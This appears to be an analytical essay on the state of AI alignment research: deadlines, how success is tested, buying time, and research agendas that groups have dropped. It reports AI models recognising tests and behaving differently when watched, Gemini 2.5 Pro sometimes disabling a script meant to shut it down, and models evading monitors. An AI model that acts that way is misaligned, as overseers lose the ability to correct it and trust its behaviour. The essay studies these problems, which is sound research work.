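Nobody knows how long alignment researchers have. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, thinks very rapid progress is likely soon and that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz adds that many people are sceptical. Someone who believes Christiano should probably not start a PhD, and a funder who believes him has little reason to make long-term grants like those of the Howard Hughes institute. If he is wrong, a field that planned only for the next year will have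 neglected the training and theory it needs later. Since opinions differ so much, it makes sense for some people to plan for a short deadline and others for a longer one.

Researchers also lack an agreed test of success. An HIV vaccine works if vaccinated people become infected less often than unvaccinated people. A model that behaves well in every test may be aligned, or it may have recognised the tests. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a model has harmful hidden aims. If the tests would expose half of such models, a clean result lowers that chance to 11 percent. If such models can usually recognise a test, and the tests would expose only one in ten, the chance falls only to 18 percent. Hiscott and Hendrycks report concerns that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, is harder to monitor for misaligned behaviour.

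### One attempt or many

Yudkowsky and others argue that alignment allows only one real attempt. Engineers usually learn from failure, and HIV researchers could try again after the STEP trial. But a badly aligned system powerful enough to take control would not let anyone correct it. Researchers would therefore have to get the first system that powerful right using only what they had learned from weaker ones. Those lessons might not carry over, just as Merck's results in monkeys did not carry over to people.

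Others reply that no single system marks the change, because companies release a slightly stronger model every few months and can find faults in each, fix them and use it to watch the next. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, quoted in Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*, says his company sees no very significant scheming or collusion, and so can use models to monitor other models. Amodei thinks that with the right choices people can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, but says Amodei asserts the rest without arguing for it.

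Suppose ten generations of models separate today's from one that could take control, and each has a 5 percent chance of developing a dangerous fault. If nobody can correct a fault, the chance of getting through all ten safely is 60 percent. If developers catch and fix nine faults in ten, the chance rises to 95 percent. But if they can do so only for the first eight generations, because the last two are good at hiding faults, the chance is 87 percent. The two sides disagree mostly about those last generations. Successful corrections on early models are good evidence that developers can correct the next one, but much weaker evidence that they can correct a model that has learned how its monitors work.

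Partial results in alignment research have unusual commercial value. A method that makes a chatbot follow instructions more reliably improves the product at once, whereas a half-working reactor produces no electricity to sell. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to guide its training. Alignment researchers helped develop it, and it became a standard part of building chatbots. Such results pay for more research, but they also make AI more profitable, which may bring the deadline closer.

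AI systems now do part of the research. The mathematical results of 2026 show how quickly this can change a field's prospects, but alignment has no equivalent of Lean, the language used to check mathematical proofs. If a model proposes a way to align its successor, people have to judge the proposal, and a misaligned model might propose something that only looks sound. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls the companies' plans for using AI to speed up safety research "nebulous" and does not expect them to produce a solution within a year or two.

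### Buying time

If the main difficulty is the deadline, moving it would help every approach. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower progress so that work on the risks could keep up. His follow-up essay of 30 November announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The company wanted at least six more weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

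The next day, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated the effect in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He puts the median delay to dangerous capabilities at two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The six weeks cause a delay of only a few days because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

Amodei's other proposal, which does more, is for companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same group's model separately. In the table below, their last column refers to AI far beyond human ability.

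| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days, or 60–90 days for Lifland | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The two analyses reach very similar results, but they use the same model, so any mistake in it would affect both. Both also assume that the wait lasts throughout the period of rapid progress, whereas Anthropic has promised only an experiment.

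A 37-day delay would give a field of 1,100 people about 110 extra person-years. The 100 employees Anthropic is moving will add nearly as much, 100 person-years, in a year. If alignment research mainly needs more labour, a year of their work would help about as much as the delay. If it depends on ideas that build on one another over years, as the argument about stacking implies, neither the extra people nor a 37-day delay would help much.

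Lifland thinks the world needs many years, and that getting them would require an agreement with China. He would pause AI development now to help reach that agreement. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compared Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He now thinks slowing only to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison (Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Amodei answers that a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first and the world would lose its benefits. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

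### The four fields compared

| | Fusion | Alzheimer's drugs | HIV vaccines | Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deadline | None; target dates passed without ending the field | None; the 2025 goal passed and funding continued | None, though better preventive drugs reduce the need | Possibly within a few years, set by progress in AI |
| Interim measures | Triple product, fusion power and gain; good for the physics | Amyloid and tau levels; disputed | Immune responses; misleading in the past, better chosen now | Behaviour in tests; a model may recognise them |
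| Main funders | Governments, weapons programmes, private investors | US government, drug companies, charities | Mostly the US government | AI companies, a few philanthropists, some government institutes |
| Live approaches | Several, with tokamaks and lasers furthest ahead | Many, with 158 potential therapies in trials | Few, with vaccines given in stages the main hope | Many labels, but perhaps few independent ideas |
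| Value of partial success | Scientific knowledge and better magnets, but no power to sell | High, since even a modest delay in decline helps patients | Considerable, since partial protection prevents infections | High for today's products, disputed for more powerful systems |

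## Research agendas that alignment groups have dropped or changed

The best-known alignment groups have already dropped or changed several research agendas. MIRI gave up its main research effort in 2020 and later stopped most of its technical work. OpenAI closed its Superalignment team ten months after announcing it. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely. In each case, some well-informed people think the group made a mistake.

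### MIRI

In the 2010s MIRI worked mainly on agent foundations, its mathematical approach to alignment. Its researchers thought nobody understood goals and reasoning well enough to say what a safe system would be, even with unlimited computing power, so they looked for exact definitions first.

One problem was how an AI could trust its successor. Suppose an AI may build a successor only if it can prove that the successor will act safely, and the successor must follow the same rule. To rely on the successor's proofs, the AI has to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that no consistent system capable of ordinary arithmetic can prove this about its own proofs. The AI could therefore approve only successors that use a weaker system of proof than its own, even though people would want it to hand over to better ones.

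MIRI also asked how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues found a method, logical induction, which guarantees that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits against its probabilities while risking only a limited sum. This was progress on an old question, but the method is far too slow to use and doesn't provide a way to align a neural network.

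In 2020, Soares said that MIRI's newer research push, which began in 2017, had largely failed. Part of its aim was to find new foundations for AI that people could understand more easily than ordinary neural networks. MIRI kept most of the work secret, partly because it might have helped others build powerful AI sooner. It also didn't say in advance what result would count as failure, so outsiders had to take its word that the work had been promising and that it no longer was.

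MIRI began scaling back its alignment research in late 2020 and moving into communications and policy in 2023. It parted ways with its agent foundations team in 2024, though some members continued the work elsewhere. MIRI was not forced to change by a lack of money. It had spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, and expected to end 2024 with $16 million, enough for just over two years. The new strategy put its income at some risk, because MIRI didn't know whether the donors who had paid for its research would also pay for campaigning.

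In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. MIRI's governance researchers also drafted an international agreement to halt development of superhuman AI, and in 2026 MIRI was still campaigning for one.

Wei Dai, who has argued with MIRI about strategy for many years, thought around 2011 that it was too sure it could solve alignment quickly, and in 2024 that it was too sure nobody could. He put the chance of disaster from an alignment failure at about 50 percent, which he considered more than enough to justify a pause. He worried that if alignment research appeared to advance in the next few years, whether or not the advance was real, MIRI would lose its credibility on every other risk. A MIRI employee replied that it should lose credibility if its predictions were bad, and that major progress on alignment would be a reason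 to be less confident in a shutdown. But Yudkowsky doubts that today's institutions can tell real alignment progress from bogus work, and if he is right, apparent progress would not be a fair test of MIRI's predictions.

A researcher whom MIRI once supported complained instead that, because MIRI had pioneered agent foundations, many people took its declaration of defeat to mean that the whole approach was doomed. The researcher argued that one group's failure doesn't justify that conclusion, particularly when the group's most recent work was secret and on something else.

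### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI gave a new team four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, one of the company's founders, and Jan Leike led the team. They planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, check that it was trustworthy, and then use large amounts of computing power to run it on most of the remaining work.

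OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then. The amount was fixed, so if the company's capacity doubled every year, the pledge would shrink to 2.5 percent of the total by mid-2026. OpenAI also set a rough test of success, which was for the team to convince other machine learning and safety researchers that it had solved the problem.

The team's best-known experiment, published that December, simulated people supervising a system smarter than themselves. The researchers trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as the much weaker GPT-2. With an adjusted training method, GPT-4 typically performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks, so it did not simply copy its teacher's mistakes. The researchers warned that the comparison was imperfect because a future model, having learned from so much human writing, might find human mistakes easier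 to imitate than GPT-4 found its teacher's.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team, saying it would spread the work across its other research groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and never provided the promised share.

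Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks to lead a team working on much the same questions. Sutskever founded a company, Safe Superintelligence. Leo Gao, who had worked on the December experiment, stayed at OpenAI and did interpretability research.

No result had shown that the plan would fail. The team lost its sponsor's support, as the two HIV vaccine consortia did in 2025, but its members could easily find other employers that would fund the same research. The team no longer exists, although its four-year deadline is not until July 2027.

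### From full explanation to practical uses

Interpretability researchers originally hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks, explaining step by step how their parts produce their behaviour. People could then look for a model's hidden aims directly, even if it behaved well in every test. According to Wiblin, the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of the field's founders, told Wiblin in a 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours that the most ambitious version of interpretability was probably dead.

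Early studies of individual neurons in neural networks found many that responded to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Most researchers came to explain this by superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. To separate these concepts, researchers trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to represent the first one's activity as a combination of a few features from a very long list. They hoped each feature would have a single meaning.

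Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, explains why the team then changed direction. The team had been measuring how accurately the autoencoders reproduced a model's activity, but nobody knew how accurate they had to be. It learned much more by trying to use them. For example, it had predicted that detectors built from the features the autoencoders found would work better on unfamiliar data, which was mostly wrong. The autoencoders were still good at finding things nobody had thought to look for.

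Nanda began *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the announcement, with a case from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to zero because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with being tested, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8 percent. The subtraction might have caused some of the bad behaviour, though Google DeepMind doubts it. The best method needed only one pair of contrasting prompts to find the pattern, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

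Google DeepMind's team now starts from a practical goal, such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested, and chooses a task on today's models that would show progress towards it. It tries the simplest methods first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, the team read its written reasoning and found that the model was confused about which of two instructions took priority. Once the prompt specified that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

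The team also sets time limits. It aims to know within two weeks whether a new direction is working, and advises extending an exploration only once unless it has led to a useful task. Suppose one direction in ten is good, and a year's work always shows whether a direction is good. A researcher who spends a year on each direction will find a good one every ten years on average. If she spends two weeks on each instead, she can try 26 a year. If a good direction has a 20 percent chance of showing some progress in two weeks, she will find one about every two years, ignoring false alarms and time spent following up. The two-week limit finds good directions faster as long as that chance is above about 4 percent, but she will always miss directions that need years to show any progress.

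Google DeepMind answered "Maybe?" to the objection that it was just giving up. It gave up on complete reverse-engineering but still aimed to make advanced AI safe. The staff stayed together and kept using their skill at examining models from the inside, so the change was probably less of a setback for them than the moves between subjects that economists have studied.

Richard Ngo, who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, objected that nobody can plan an important discovery by asking what it will be useful for. Newton could not have said in advance how mechanics would be used, let alone within ten years. Ngo wrote of AI safety as a whole, "man, everyone sure seems to have given up." He later explained that he mainly meant work aimed at persuading politicians and company leaders, and that he thought Google DeepMind's agenda was more principled. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that the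 vast majority of progress in the world comes from modest improvements, and that several such methods could prevent a catastrophe.

Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defended the older aim of full understanding. He argued that someone who knows why a safety method works can judge whether it will keep working in a very different model, whereas someone who only knows that it works may get no warning before it stops. He also thinks researchers can measure their progress. In 2022, explaining a simple behaviour in a small language model took more than two dozen attention heads, with over 1,500 channels between them. His team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but it did so in models it had built to be easy to understand, so the comparison makes the new method look better than it is. Gao says that every existing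 technique still scores zero on the strictest measures.

One reader told Gao that full understanding of an AI system is unattainable, because the system absorbs far more detail from the world than a person can hold in mind. Another defended Gao's position by pointing out that developers who use a practical tool to correct models may teach the models to evade it. A complete explanation might be harder to evade. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* concludes that both camps are partly right.

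A year after Google DeepMind's announcement, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly to understand a model's mechanisms completely, which has proved difficult. It now concentrates on work that should help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with some basic research on how models think.

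Lindsey's reasons come partly from events in 2026, when models attacked real people's computer systems and Anthropic then needed investigators who could work out what the models had been "thinking". Models' written reasoning is also becoming a poorer guide to this. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and OpenAI has reported a similar problem with GPT-6 Astra. This weakens part of Google DeepMind's case from 2025, when reading a model's reasoning was one of its best simple methods.

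Anthropic also had a promising alternative. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training one model to put another's internal activity into words and a second to reconstruct the activity from that description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Anthropic now uses tools of this kind to monitor models in everyday use, although Lindsey says they are not reliable enough to be the main defence.

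*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that these descriptions fail as explanations because nobody can trace which part of the activity produced which words, and the describing model can make things up. More broadly, it argues that judging interpretability by practical tasks eventually drives out research that produces only understanding.

### Did they change course too early?

In October 2026, between the two announcements, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had been wrong to abandon neurons. He and a colleague had found some of the original evidence for superposition in 2019, which he now says they misread. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an early image model had made sense to them. After he retrained the model with later design improvements but the same size and data, 99 to 100 percent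 of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

Cammarata reports similar results for language models. In one open model, Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 percent of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Another 7 percent or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent. In 2023 a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7 percent of neurons. Models and tools have improved since then, but he also says the exact figures depend on what counts as one job. He calls the essay a working hypothesis, and Goodfire has a commercial interest in it.

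Better support came from outside the company, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026). Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. They did this work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic and published it ten days before Lindsey's announcement.

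However, even if every neuron had a clear meaning, a large model uses too many of them for a person to follow. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, tested how many neurons a model needs for each token, a word or part of a word. In the parts of one model that they tested, switching off all but the strongest 7.8 percent of neurons raised its prediction error by only 2.9 percent. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on added error to 23 models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold, to nearly 290,000 of the largest model's roughly 1.3 million neurons for each token.

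Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees with Cammarata about neurons but expects superposition in the stream of information that passes between layers. If so, researchers would still have some untangling to do.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons could steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained tools, though they were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text. These findings also help the practical researchers, who don't have to train anything to find neurons because neurons are already in the model.

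Google DeepMind could not have known about this evidence in 2025, and its objection to sparse autoencoders still stands. The evidence makes studying neurons look better, but it hardly changes the odds of explaining a large model completely. It came from people who had gone back to studying neurons after most of the field had stopped.

### The dispute over easy problems

In December 2024 John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued that the whole field drifts towards easy problems. He compared it to a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see better there. In his example, Alice and Bob each spend a few months on a proposed solution to alignment. Alice chooses a hard problem, realises that she has made no progress, and leaves for policy work. Bob chooses a problem that yields small results, feels that he is making progress, and stays.

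If people leave hard problems faster than easy ones, a field could shift toward the easy ones without anyone deciding that they matter more. Suppose 100 people start on hard problems and 100 on easy ones, and each year half of the first group leave but only a tenth of the second. After three years, about 12 people remain on the hard problems and 73 on the easy ones, so the share working on hard problems has fallen from 50 percent to about 15 percent. Newcomers then learn mostly from people who work on easy problems. Wentworth proposed recruiting people with the mathematical range of a physics postdoc, who are more likely to recognise when a tool from another subject fits.

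Soares has said that alignment is roughly as difficult as other sciences people have mastered, but that they may have to master it before they can safely experiment. He has also said he is pessimistic mainly because almost nobody works on the hard parts.

Several readers replied that young fields advance through tractable work. One compared Wentworth to the language researchers who dismissed neural networks for learning surface patterns without understanding. That position became harder to defend as the networks improved. When GPT-2 came out in 2019, nobody could be sure whether its fluent nonsense was a first step towards general intelligence or a dead end. Another reader thought Alice had given up at the first obstacle, since the known objections to her problem apply to the worst case and don't rule out an imperfect solution.

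Wentworth accepted that most research in any field is poor, but he complained that in alignment the poor work is what spreads. He proposed asking whether a piece of work would still be useful once researchers had solved the rest of the problem and several other things had changed unpredictably. This is a sensible question, but people who disagree about the future will answer it differently. The two sides were closer on interpretability than they first seemed, since Wentworth thought it might be on track to solve the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have.

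Long chains of abstract reasoning go wrong easily, and a theorist may get no sign of it for years. His remedy doesn't address this weakness. Admirers of the patient approach point out that Einstein needed about ten years to get from his first idea to special relativity, but a funder who sees no results for that long can't tell whether a theorist is making progress or is lost.

### The reasons compared

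| Change | Failed results | Lack of time | Better alternative | Loss of sponsor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI drops its 2017 research push (2020) | Main reason | | | |
| MIRI leaves most technical research (2023–24) | Its own and the field's slow progress | Main reason | Policy, if governments will act | |
| OpenAI closes the Superalignment team (2024) | | | | Main reason |
| Google DeepMind drops full explanation as its aim (2025) | Disappointing sparse autoencoders | Contributed | Practical tasks on current models | |
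| Anthropic shifts its interpretability work (2026) | Full explanation proved difficult | Contributed | Tools that put a model's activity into words | |

Outsiders can best judge Google DeepMind's negative results on sparse autoencoders, because the team reported what it had predicted and what it found. Other researchers can argue that it tested the autoencoders on the wrong tasks. They can't critique MIRI's secret research in this way, so its failure should change their estimates less.

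Groups responded to the lack of time in opposite ways. MIRI concluded that technical work would come too late and tried to delay AI, while the two companies chose technical work they could use soon. An agenda that a group drops for lack of time may still be sound. If governments gave the field another ten or twenty years, agent foundations and full explanation would both be worth reconsidering, as long as enough people still knew how to work on them.

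The closure of the Superalignment team provides no evidence about its plan, so the plan does not belong in a count of abandoned agendas used to estimate how often alignment research fails.
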